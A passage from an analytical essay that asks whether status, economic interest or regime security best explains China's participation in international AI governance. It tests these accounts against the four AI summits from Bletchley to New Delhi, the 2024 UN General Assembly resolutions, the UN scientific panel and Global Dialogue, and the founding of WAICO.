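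Helping to draft an agreement gives China a material advantage as well as standing. Its officials can remove clauses that would hurt China, and any government would more readily sign a text changed in its favour. Telling the two motives apart therefore requires reading the clauses as well as the list of signatories. If China signs only after those clauses are removed, interests explain its decision, whereas standing is the better explanation if it accepts a clause that it rejected when others wrote it.

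The other kind of comparison keeps the rules the same and varies the stakes. A standards body may use the same procedures for a project worth billions to Chinese companies and for one worth almost nothing. If China sends its best people to the first and ignores the second, its participation follows commercial value. If it contributes about equally to both, equal treatment by the body may be enough for China to take part. This comparison can also separate the economic account from the security account, because a project with little commercial value may still affect censorship or the armed forces.

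### Paying for equal standing

The strongest test of the status account is whether China makes a material sacrifice in exchange for equal standing, as Japan did when it accepted limits on its warships in 1922. For a case to count, the limit has to stop China from doing something it would otherwise have done, and no separate concession, such as a tariff cut, should make up for the loss. The standing also has to be real, and a permanent share in writing the rules would give China more of it than a photograph with the American president.

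If China turned down a profitable arrangement only because the terms marked it as inferior, that would support the status account. Neither fairness nor interests would easily explain such a refusal.

Mukherjee told LSE that leading powers ask rising ones to act responsibly before they can join the club, while the rising powers see no reason to defend an order that is not theirs. He called this a "chicken and egg problem". A government that wants standing may therefore make a concession before it gains any, which an observer could mistake for fear of the technology. If that standing never comes, a status-seeking government should lose interest, whereas one that fears the technology should keep cooperating.

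Even on the status account, there is a limit to what China will give up for status. Mukherjee thought economic considerations had begun to compete with status in how China and India responded to Russia's war in Ukraine. China's refusal to make a very large sacrifice would therefore be weak evidence against his theory, but its refusal to make even a small one would be strong evidence.

### Obstacles to inference

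Official statements about fairness are poor evidence of China's motives, because making them requires no sacrifice. A government that only wanted chips would also call the export controls discriminatory. The statements become stronger evidence when China gives something up to act on them, for example by supporting a fair procedure that then produces a result it dislikes.

Hosts may also invite China to help with the drafting when they expect it to agree, and leave it out when they expect trouble. A larger role in drafting would then coincide with fuller participation without causing it. The American attempt to extend the Council of Europe convention to national security shows that negotiators sometimes consider who will be able to join when they choose the content of a text. The best evidence would come from cases where China gets a role for reasons unrelated to its expected position, such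 as a rotating chair or a rule that admits every state.

There are also few cases to test the accounts against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is 70 percent likely to do more after it gets a fuller seat if it cares mainly about status, and 40 percent likely if it cares mainly about its other interests. One case of China doing more would then multiply the odds in favour of status by only 1.75. Five such cases would multiply them by about 16 if they were independent, but they are unlikely to be. If one instruction from the top leadership to be more active abroad lay behind all five, they would count for little more than one.

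The United States has made the accounts harder to tell apart by stepping back from multilateral AI rules under President Trump, even as it builds its own groups such as Pax Silica. This leaves leadership positions open, and every account predicts that China will take them. If China wants status, these positions offer rank. If it wants material gain, they let it control the agenda while giving up little. If it worries about the regime's security, they give it a chance to keep inspections and political conditions out of the rules. China's greater activity since 2025 is therefore weak evidence for any one motive.

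China's use of the positions it takes is more telling. Chairing a body that the United States has left brings less of the recognition that Mukherjee describes, because that recognition has to come from the existing great powers. If China mainly wants to be their equal, it should try to bring the United States back in, even if that means sharing the lead. It should be content for the United States to stay away if it mainly wants control.

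## The AI safety summits: did a fuller seat bring fuller participation?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China attended all four and endorsed the main text at each except Seoul. Each host gave China a somewhat different role, so the summits can be used to test whether a larger role leads China to participate more. The test is rough because the hosts also moved the agenda from catastrophic risk towards economic development, which suited China whatever its role.

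### Bletchley: invited, but not to everything

British politicians argued over whether China should attend. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider the invitation, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported criticism from others in his party. Truss argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She also cited Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from its 5G networks. Sunak kept the invitation open. Singer and colleagues thought his government had calculated that China's presence was critical.

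On the first day, China played much the same role as other countries. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Zeng Yi chaired one of the eight roundtables, on unpredictable advances in AI capability, while ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain chaired three of the others. The summary of Zeng's session, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), includes a warning that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it is released. That warning has become more awkward for China as its companies have come to rely on open-weight models.

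Wu said in his speech that large and small countries alike had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. This was nearly the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published the month before. His delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries.

China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In the preamble, they called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Britain hosted the negotiations and published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is unclear how much of the wording came from Chinese officials.

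On the second day Britain divided the governments into two groups. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak was to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other countries' representatives to agree next steps. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) named the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN among those expected in Sunak's opening session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. China was not among them. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on television that some sessions were for "like-minded countries", so it "might not be appropriate for China to join".

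Wu was nevertheless at Bletchley that day. His ministry disclosed on the Friday that he had attended a ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the official handshakes or group photograph, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places him in the leaders' closed-door meetings, but the ministry's description and the British programme fit Donelan's session better. Protocol may also partly explain his low visibility, since he was junior to the others present.

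Sunak's group produced the more practical of the two agreements. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, with ten companies, none of them Chinese, agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, including for risks to national security. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests" and, where it was safe, to share results with countries where a model would be used. The UK government published these terms in *Safety Testing* (2023).

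Reuters reported that China did not back the testing plan and that its technology ministry declined to say why. But China was apparently not invited to the session that produced the plan, so its absence doesn't show that it refused. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that all the countries present supported a scientific report on AI risks, but that only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing.

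The status account doesn't explain China's conduct at Bletchley especially well. China signed a text prepared under British leadership at a summit where Britain left it out of the small group. It can't have been very surprised, because Britain had published its plan for the group in mid-October and Dowden spoke on the day of the declaration. The economic and security accounts predict that China would sign, since the declaration required little of it and brought no inspections. China also didn't withhold its signature to bargain over chips, although the United States had expanded its export controls the month before. The best evidence that Beijing cared about its standing is that the ministry told the press Wu had been there when Britain would not say so.

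### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report gave China a more equal place than the testing plan did. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner based in Canada, to chair it, and provided the secretariat. Representatives of the countries at Bletchley, including China, were to sit on an advisory panel. The report would summarize existing research and make no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023).

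Several Chinese experts worked on the January 2025 edition, published as the *International AI Safety Report*. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the Beijing research group, was on the writing team. Singer and colleagues counted three leading Chinese scientists among those overseeing the work. This involvement counts as contributing on the scale of participation, a level above endorsing.

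China had an equal seat on the panel but no prospect of leading it, because Britain had chosen the chair. Mukherjee's theory would predict some pressure to open up the leadership, but there is little sign of any. All three accounts can explain why China took part. Membership gave Chinese scientists recognition and let China see what other governments knew, without subjecting any company or data centre to inspection.

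The report appeared a month after China banned mineral exports to the United States, and its Chinese contributors were still in place. This suggests that Beijing kept the scientific work separate from the trade dispute, but only weakly, because most of the writing was probably finished before the ban and withdrawing a few scientists would have given China no leverage over chips.

### Seoul: leaders, ministers and companies

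South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. It produced three separate agreements, and China's position differed in each.

The leaders who met on 21 May represented the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley, so China had no opportunity to accept or reject the text they issued. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". They supported the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and wanted to work with the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe, all created by groups that did not include China. They also welcomed the UN's work on AI and promised to bring a wide range of others into the discussion.

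China took part in person when ministers met the following day, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it among the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement with the EU. Brazil and Ireland, which had attended Bletchley, are also missing from the list, while New Zealand is on it, so a country may be missing for ordinary reasons, such as a minister not travelling or a government being slow to approve the text. China, however, did have people in Seoul who could have signed.

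Beijing's reasons for not signing remain unclear. The ministers agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by the most advanced AI, which is hardly stronger than the "catastrophic" harm China had acknowledged six months before, so China probably wasn't objecting to talk of extreme risk. It might have disliked a more specific clause, or not wanted to be associated with the other signatories.

The status account predicts that a rising power will attend a summit run by others and may then decline to sign, as China did at Seoul. But the same group of governments shut China out of the leaders' sessions at both Bletchley and Seoul, and China signed the declaration at Bletchley. Exclusion alone therefore cannot explain why it declined to sign at Seoul.

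At Bletchley, all the governments agreed on the declaration before the smaller group met. At Seoul, the smaller group met first, so China would have been signing a day after others had set the direction without it, which would have looked more like following. This is a plausible explanation for why China did not sign, but it deserves less weight than a prediction would, because nobody would have guessed beforehand that the order of two meetings would matter so much.

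The third agreement was between governments and companies. The UK government announced on the opening day that sixteen companies had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Signatories were also to publish how they assess risks and when they would hold a model back. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, alongside the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI, according to MLex (2025).

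Zhipu AI accepted a voluntary limit at a summit where the Chinese government did not sign the ministerial statement, and two more Chinese companies accepted the same limit nearly nine months later. All three had commercial reasons, because a promise made alongside Google, OpenAI and Microsoft may reassure foreign customers. The government evidently did not stop them, but it took on no obligation itself. Their signatures are better evidence of what Chinese companies want abroad than of what the state wants.

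### A network founded without China

At the leaders' session in Seoul, the ten countries and the EU also agreed to launch an international network on the science of AI safety, according to China Daily (2024). They attached a statement of intent to their declaration and promised to promote cooperation between their AI safety institutes. The US institute became the network's first chair. China was absent from the session and had no official institute that could join the network.

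On Mukherjee's account, a rising power should try to discredit a closed institution that treats it unfairly. China instead set up a counterpart, CnAISDA, whose founding text gave AI safety institutes a "proactive role" in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. Singer and colleagues saw this as a sign that China was willing to work on advanced AI outside the UN, its usual preferred forum. China was acting like a government that wants to join, or at least be treated as a peer, and still expects to gain something from the other institutes.

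The network was less exclusive in practice than its founding suggests. The British institute had already reached out to Chinese organizations, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of AI, a member of CnAISDA, on testing models for weaknesses. The United States was harder to work with. It had put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organizations, and lawmakers had proposed limits on joint AI research with China. American support for the network had also become uncertain. The United States had committed 11 million dollars, but 3.8 million of that was to pass through its aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled. Ten jurisdictions had founded safety institutes by the time of the Paris summit, but when France and India announced theirs that January, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

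Security concerns would not necessarily keep China out. Foreign institutes can already download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, so joint testing of those models would reveal relatively little, although tests of unreleased models or the data centres that train them would reveal much more. An application by CnAISDA would show whether China wanted to join, and the members' reply would show whether they had excluded it deliberately.

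### Paris: a higher rank and a different agenda

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative, a far more senior figure than Wu. It also endorsed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not endorse.

Their objections differed. Washington wanted to talk about opportunity, and US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, as Singer and colleagues recount, that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

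China went further in Paris than in Seoul by signing the summit statement and sending a higher-ranking delegate. In Paris the host had not excluded China from a separate leaders' text, so the change is in the direction the status account predicts. But the statement also emphasized access and development, which China had been asking for since 2023, and did little to constrain developers, so a government interested only in markets would have signed it too.

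Zhang's rank has another possible explanation. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January had made AI a priority for the Chinese leadership, and DeepSeek's chief executive soon met Li Qiang and Xi. That winter, China was sending senior people to talk about AI even where no one had offered it a fuller seat. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, warned against "reckless competition among countries" in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, in a speech that MIRI quotes.

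### New Delhi: a share in the drafting

India held the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). There is direct evidence that a Chinese expert worked on the summit's text. Liang Zheng, vice dean of a governance institute at Tsinghua University, sat in one of the summit's working groups, took part in several rounds of preparatory talks, and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. This account comes from a news item by his own institute (I-AIIG, 2026), which does not identify any clause that he changed.

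Liang's group dealt with "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency", which in the declaration mainly covers energy use and infrastructure. Secure and trusted AI was a separate theme. A Chinese role in drafting that theme would have been a better test of whether China accepts more on safety when it helps write the terms.

There was little on safety to accept in any case. A revised draft of 10 February, which EU member states received as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), promised to respect national sovereignty and described nearly every initiative as voluntary. It mostly proposed to "take note of" these initiatives, diplomats' usual phrase for acknowledging something without committing to it. Its security section favoured "industry-led voluntary measures", and the draft did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of human control.

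The final declaration included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Eighty-six countries and two international organizations had endorsed it by 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. China, the United States and Britain all endorsed it, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Washington and London had not signed the Paris statement, so a text they were both willing to sign was unlikely to cause Beijing difficulty.

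China's delegate was Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology like Wu. He presented Xi's 2023 Initiative to the plenary and promised support for AI in the Global South. I-AIIG's summary of his speech mentions risks that countries must face together, but not equal rights. Perhaps China had less need to complain once it had a proper part in the preparations, or perhaps it saw little point in demanding a voice for developing countries at a summit that one of them was hosting.

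China had a larger part in the drafting at New Delhi, but this does not seem to have made it participate more. Its delegate ranked lower than in Paris, and one participant called the Chinese presence "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, which would have reduced the size of any Chinese delegation. India was also presenting itself as a counterweight to both China and the United States, which gave Beijing a reason not to raise the summit's profile. Neither explanation has much to do with the six questions about a forum's rules.

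### What the four summits add up to

The table applies those questions to the summits, except for the two whose answers hardly changed. Each government decided for itself whether to endorse the main text, and China could always take its proposals to the UN instead.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who led? | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France and India | India |
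| China's share in the drafting | Unclear | None in the leaders' text; unclear in the ministers' | Unclear | An expert advised on the final documents |
| Did anything set China apart? | Absent from the leaders' session and the photograph | Absent from the leaders' session | Nothing obvious | Nothing obvious |
| Cost of signing | Very low | Low | Very low | Almost none |
| China's response | Signed | Took part, did not sign | Signed | Signed |

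Of the summits, Seoul provides the strongest evidence for the status account. The ministers' statement was voluntary and placed little burden on signatories, so the economic account predicts that China would sign, and so does the security account unless some clause worried Beijing. China's decision not to sign is easier to explain if it was unhappy with its status there. Bletchley is slight evidence against the status account, because China signed there despite being treated as less than an equal. All three accounts predict China's signatures at Paris and New Delhi, so those signatures provide almost no evidence for one account over another.

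China signed at Bletchley, where the text was most concerned with catastrophe, so it was willing to endorse warnings about extreme risk before the summits' agenda moved from safety to development. The softer texts of 2025 and 2026 made signing even easier, but they can't have been a condition for it.

American policy doesn't explain the pattern either. China signed alongside the United States at Bletchley and New Delhi, signed without it in Paris, and didn't sign in Seoul, where the United States did. A government that mainly wanted to oppose Washington, or to fill the gaps it left, would have been more consistent.

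China's participation never went beyond endorsing the summit texts, except that individual Chinese experts gave advice. No summit offered China the chair or a burdensome limit on equal terms, so we can't tell from the summits what it would give up for either. Including China had some practical value, because Chinese scientists helped with the safety report and Chinese companies made public commitments. Both results followed from meetings that hawks in London had not wanted China to attend.

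Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It signed the Seoul ministerial statement but was not part of the leaders' group there, so it has no obvious reason to bring that group back. If the Swiss let Chinese officials help draft a text on testing dangerous models, and China accepted for the first time a duty to share results, the case for status as a motive would be much stronger. If China instead used its role in the drafting to remove that duty, security would be the better explanation.

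## The United Nations: equal votes or useful majorities?

China calls the United Nations "the main channel" for governing AI. In the General Assembly it has one vote, the same as the United States and every other member, so the Assembly treats it at least as fairly as most international bodies do. But developing countries hold most of the votes, and a government that can speak for them will usually win votes there.

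On the six questions about a forum, China does about as well in the Assembly as any other great power. Any member may propose a resolution. By custom, no permanent member of the Security Council provides the Assembly's president, so neither China nor the United States can hold that office. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, and abstentions don't count. Taking part commits China to little, because most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations.

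China has roughly a sixth of the world's people but only one of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. It makes up for this through the Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries. China doesn't count itself a member, but the coalition speaks at the UN as "the Group of 77 and China". Even without China, its members hold more than two-thirds of the Assembly's seats.

On economic questions, the developing countries' majority can be overwhelming. In 2024 the Assembly's Second Committee, where all members discuss economic and financial matters, approved a draft resolution on trade and development by 129 votes to 2, with Israel and the United States opposed and 47 countries abstaining (United Nations, *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*). A year later, only Argentina and the United States voted against a draft on technology for development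 (UN General Assembly, 2025).

At the IMF, by contrast, China wants votes to follow economic weight more closely. A government committed to the equality of all states would struggle to defend both this and equal votes at the UN. A desire for parity with the United States could explain both positions, since each would bring China level or nearly level with Washington. But so could a desire only to win votes, so China's preferred voting rules don't reveal its motive. How it uses its votes on AI is better evidence.

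### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, 78/265. It introduced the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, with 54 other states on 11 March 2024 (UN General Assembly, 2024). The UN General Assembly catalogue lists China among the sponsors that joined later. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

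China then proposed its own resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), which passed on 1 July with American support. The earlier, American-led resolution eventually had 123 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

Much of the wording in the Chinese-led resolution comes from the American-led one, which makes the differences easier to see.

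| | American-led (78/265) | Chinese-led (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | Helping developing countries build AI capacity |
| Human rights | Must be respected; states should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Must be respected |
| Privacy | Part of the definition of trustworthy AI, with further clauses on personal data | Not mentioned |
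| Testing | Encouraged before deployment, along with outside reporting of flaws and incidents | No equivalent clause |
| Trade and technology | Technology transfer on agreed terms; trusted data flows across borders | Technology transfer on agreed terms; a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Military uses | Excluded | Excluded |
| New UN body | None | None |

Both texts define trustworthy AI as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and respectful of human rights. The Chinese-led text omits "privacy preserving", which is in the American-led definition, but its drafters may just have been shortening a long list, since they also left out "responsible". The Chinese-led text also covers risk more briefly, saying only that misuse "could pose potential risks and challenges", whereas the American-led text lists discrimination, invasions of privacy, poorer access to information,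 accidents and malicious actors.

The missing safety clauses are weak evidence that China opposes them, because a resolution about training and infrastructure has less reason to cover testing. China had just sponsored a text that included such clauses, and had also sponsored an appeal to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". China apparently accepts such language when nobody will check its compliance, but adds little of it to its own drafts.

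China's additions mostly concern trade. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) mentioned the clause on a non-discriminatory business environment in its opening sentence. In the preamble, the Assembly also noted with concern that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. China regards the US export controls as discriminatory and would probably cite both passages against them, although neither names any country or measure.

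The United States could accept these passages because other clauses limit them. A supplier can still refuse to transfer technology, since any transfer must be "on mutually agreed terms". The "equal rights" of China's 2023 Initiative became "equal opportunities", subject to respect for intellectual property. The Assembly endorsed a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but in development cooperation, a much narrower claim than China's about AI governance.

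American diplomats had limited their own resolution to "the non-military domain" before China repeated the limit in stronger terms, so the exclusion was not a Chinese demand imposed on others. By excluding military uses, both governments kept their armed forces out of the discussion and left them to other forums, including the Assembly's separate votes on autonomous weapons.

China's conduct that spring is some of the better evidence for the status account. In March it sponsored an American-led text with demanding language on human rights, but in May it didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, which was also voluntary. China had an equal standing in the Assembly that it lacked in Seoul, because it could have asked for a vote on any clause. But sponsoring the American-led resolution also made it easier to ask Washington to support the Chinese-led one in July, and signing in Seoul offered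 no such return.

### From advice to a scientific panel

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Two of its 39 members were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. They served as individuals, so their views did not commit China. In its final report in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue but not, at that stage, an agency with the power to enforce rules.

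Governments took up the panel and the dialogue later that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. China had already indicated that its priority was capacity-building. In resolution 78/311, which China proposed, the Assembly looked forward to the advisory body's final report and to "discussions on capacity-building" under the Compact.

Negotiations over the details, led by Spain and Costa Rica, ended in consensus in August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, emphasized sovereignty, equity and transparency, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its demands for capacity-building and a meaningful role in AI governance. The EU stressed the panel's scientific independence and a place for non-governmental groups in the dialogue. These statements come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action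 on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The group evidently conceded something, but its joint statement doesn't show what, or whether China was the member that objected. China's requests at the UN are generally hard to trace because delegates bargain over most of the wording in private, and a coalition's position may reflect China's wishes or those of a hundred other countries.

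There is no clear sign that China tried to weaken the panel, and it had little need to, because the panel does not regulate or inspect. Its 40 experts issue an annual report that analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Guterres recommended 40 to the Assembly (AP, 2026). He included two Americans and two Chinese, Song Haitao, who works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and an AI research institute in the city, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing (AP, 2026). Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who warned the Security Council about extinction, is not on the panel. His absence is weak evidence of Beijing's preferences, because governments did not choose the experts directly.

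On 12 February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Uruguay, again speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

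With two of the panel's 40 experts, China has no more control over it than the United States has. China accepted a list of names it had not drawn up, under terms that Spain and Costa Rica had negotiated. A state content with fair treatment would do this, but so would one looking for a diplomatic victory, because China gave up nothing by voting yes and the vote left Washington almost alone.

### Digital sovereignty in Geneva

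The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia co-chairing the process. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, again called the UN the main channel for AI governance and asked for a focus on capacity-building. According to the Xinhua report *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (闫, 2026), he said digital sovereignty means that countries may choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides".

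China has long used "cyber sovereignty" to mean a state's right to control the internet within its borders. Jia's definition seems closer to a right to choose one's own suppliers. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia could invoke it if Washington pressed it to avoid Chinese models or data centres, which would help Chinese companies sell abroad. The definition would equally protect a government that preferred American products.

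The right belongs to countries, however, not to the people who use AI, so Chinese regulators could still decide which foreign models people in China may use and what those models may say. Digital sovereignty therefore fits all three accounts of China's motives, because it treats every state as an equal, protects an export market and allows censorship to continue.

Later that month, China went further at a UN forum on how states should behave in cyberspace. In a position paper, it reasserted the right to choose and opposed "technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements". It also proposed a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

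This testing system is closer to real oversight than anything else China has asked for at the UN. It would do more than the panel, whose experts only review published work. But it might require China to open up less than the United States, because outsiders can already test China's open-weight models but need permission to examine the inner workings of closed American ones. It would also address Beijing's fear of attacks by American models. If China agreed to let UN testers examine its unreleased models on the same terms, the proposal would be much stronger evidence that China accepts equal limits.

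Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN in New York, was more cautious about rules at a briefing on 31 July. He said that too much regulation would "stifle innovation" but that giving companies free rein would be dangerous. He called the UN "the main channel and the main platform for global governance on AI" and presented WAICO, founded two weeks earlier, as a complement to it.

The same briefing suggests why developing countries support China. Moses Jeres, of Zambia's UN mission, said that most African countries lack computing power, not talent or ambition, and that promises of access made in Shanghai were "of real consequence". Pakistan's ambassador wanted help with data, models and tools as well as finished products. China Daily (2026), which reported the event, is a state newspaper with a strong incentive to pick favourable remarks. Still, these are practical requests, and countries that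 make them have a reason to vote with China even if they don't care about China's status.

### A smaller majority for a Russian draft

The disagreement between China and the United States sharpened in September 2026. In the Security Council, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Fu said that opposing such cooperation helped some major powers try to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, does not specify which restrictions China wanted.

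China was still willing to talk to Washington outside the UN. After Xi's visit to the White House that month, the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the planned AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance and also asked for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China evidently doesn't use "main channel" to mean the only channel. Talks with Washington give it a status the Assembly can't, as one of two leading AI powers rather than one of 193 members.

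In November Russia asked the Second Committee to adopt a resolution supporting the scientific panel and the dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that the draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said it also declared that a few companies and states should not monopolize the technology. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) named Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. China was not on that list, but it voted in favour.

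The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian media counted 42 abstentions, but the UN's press release gave 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The United States and the EU both objected to the Russian draft, although the EU had welcomed the panel and the dialogue in 2025. Whichever count of abstentions is used, fewer than half of the delegations that recorded a position supported the draft. The developing countries' majority is therefore less dependable on AI than on trade. It was enough to pass a text, but a government that wanted the leading powers to accept the UN as the main channel would gain little from a vote that pushed the Europeans to side with the United States.

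China's vote fits the search for majorities a little better than the search for recognition. China backed a draft that divided the panel's supporters, and the clause against monopolies matched its own complaints. But India and Brazil voted the same way, and they would not have done that to help China escape export controls. Beijing may also have kept some distance from Moscow by not joining the sponsors.

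The Russian draft required respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quoted the sentence, which is almost identical to one in the American-led resolution of 2024. North Korea co-sponsored the Russian draft. Endorsing such a general statement therefore reveals very little about a government, and the same is true of China's acceptance of similar words in 2024. Chinese support for a UN body that examined how states use AI for surveillance would reveal more.

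### Would China accept a strong UN body?

If China supports the UN because it values equality, we would expect it to accept strong UN bodies that it does not control, but if it mainly wants votes and weak obligations, we would expect it to withdraw its support once those bodies do more than advise.

China has accepted several arrangements that other countries led. Spain and Costa Rica negotiated the terms of the panel, and two other small or medium-sized countries chaired the dialogue. In 2023 China supported talks on an international AI institution within the UN, and in 2026 it proposed global testing for cybersecurity risk. These positions go beyond what the United States now accepts.

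None of these UN measures on AI has yet restricted China's freedom of action. The panel reviews research, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. In its own resolution, China asked for "voluntary and transparent" cooperation and for a report from the Secretary-General "within existing resources". China has also been on the winning side each time the UN adopted or approved one of these AI texts, so there has been no chance to see whether it would respect a fair procedure that went against it.

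Nobody has put a strong UN body on AI to a vote, so it would be unfair to conclude that China supports the UN's work on AI only while its bodies are weak. China has accepted chemical weapons inspectors but resisted stronger UN human rights rules. This suggests that it might agree to UN tests of whether a model can help make weapons or attack power grids, but would resist an inquiry into censorship, even one that also covered American companies.

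The UN's rules also protect China from having limits on AI forced on it. A General Assembly majority can recommend limits but can't bind members to them. A treaty would bind China only if it joined, and China could veto any limits proposed in the Security Council. Beijing can therefore safely call the UN the main channel for AI governance, whatever its motive.

Governments could learn more about China's motives by giving the scientific panel a modest power, such as the right to ask AI companies for their safety test results and publish any refusal. The panel would ask American and Chinese developers alike and would not need to visit data centres. If China cared mostly about equal treatment, it should accept this. If it insisted that each government decide whether its companies may answer, a desire to control information would better explain its position. If it agreed only in return for chips,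 the better explanation would be that it was bargaining.

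## The World AI Cooperation Organization: why China founded its own body

China was building the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, while calling the UN the main channel for AI governance. In most forums, China asks the organizers for fairer rules. But China proposed WAICO and provides its headquarters, so other states can hold it to the same standards of fairness it applies to them.

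### From one proposal to 38 signatories

The Chinese government announced its plan for the organization on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and provisionally chose Shanghai as the headquarters, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Vladimir Putin backed the plan in talks with Xi in February 2026. In June 2026 the State Council Information Office said that China was speeding up work on the organization. The office presented it as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide", CGTN (2026) reported.

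Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

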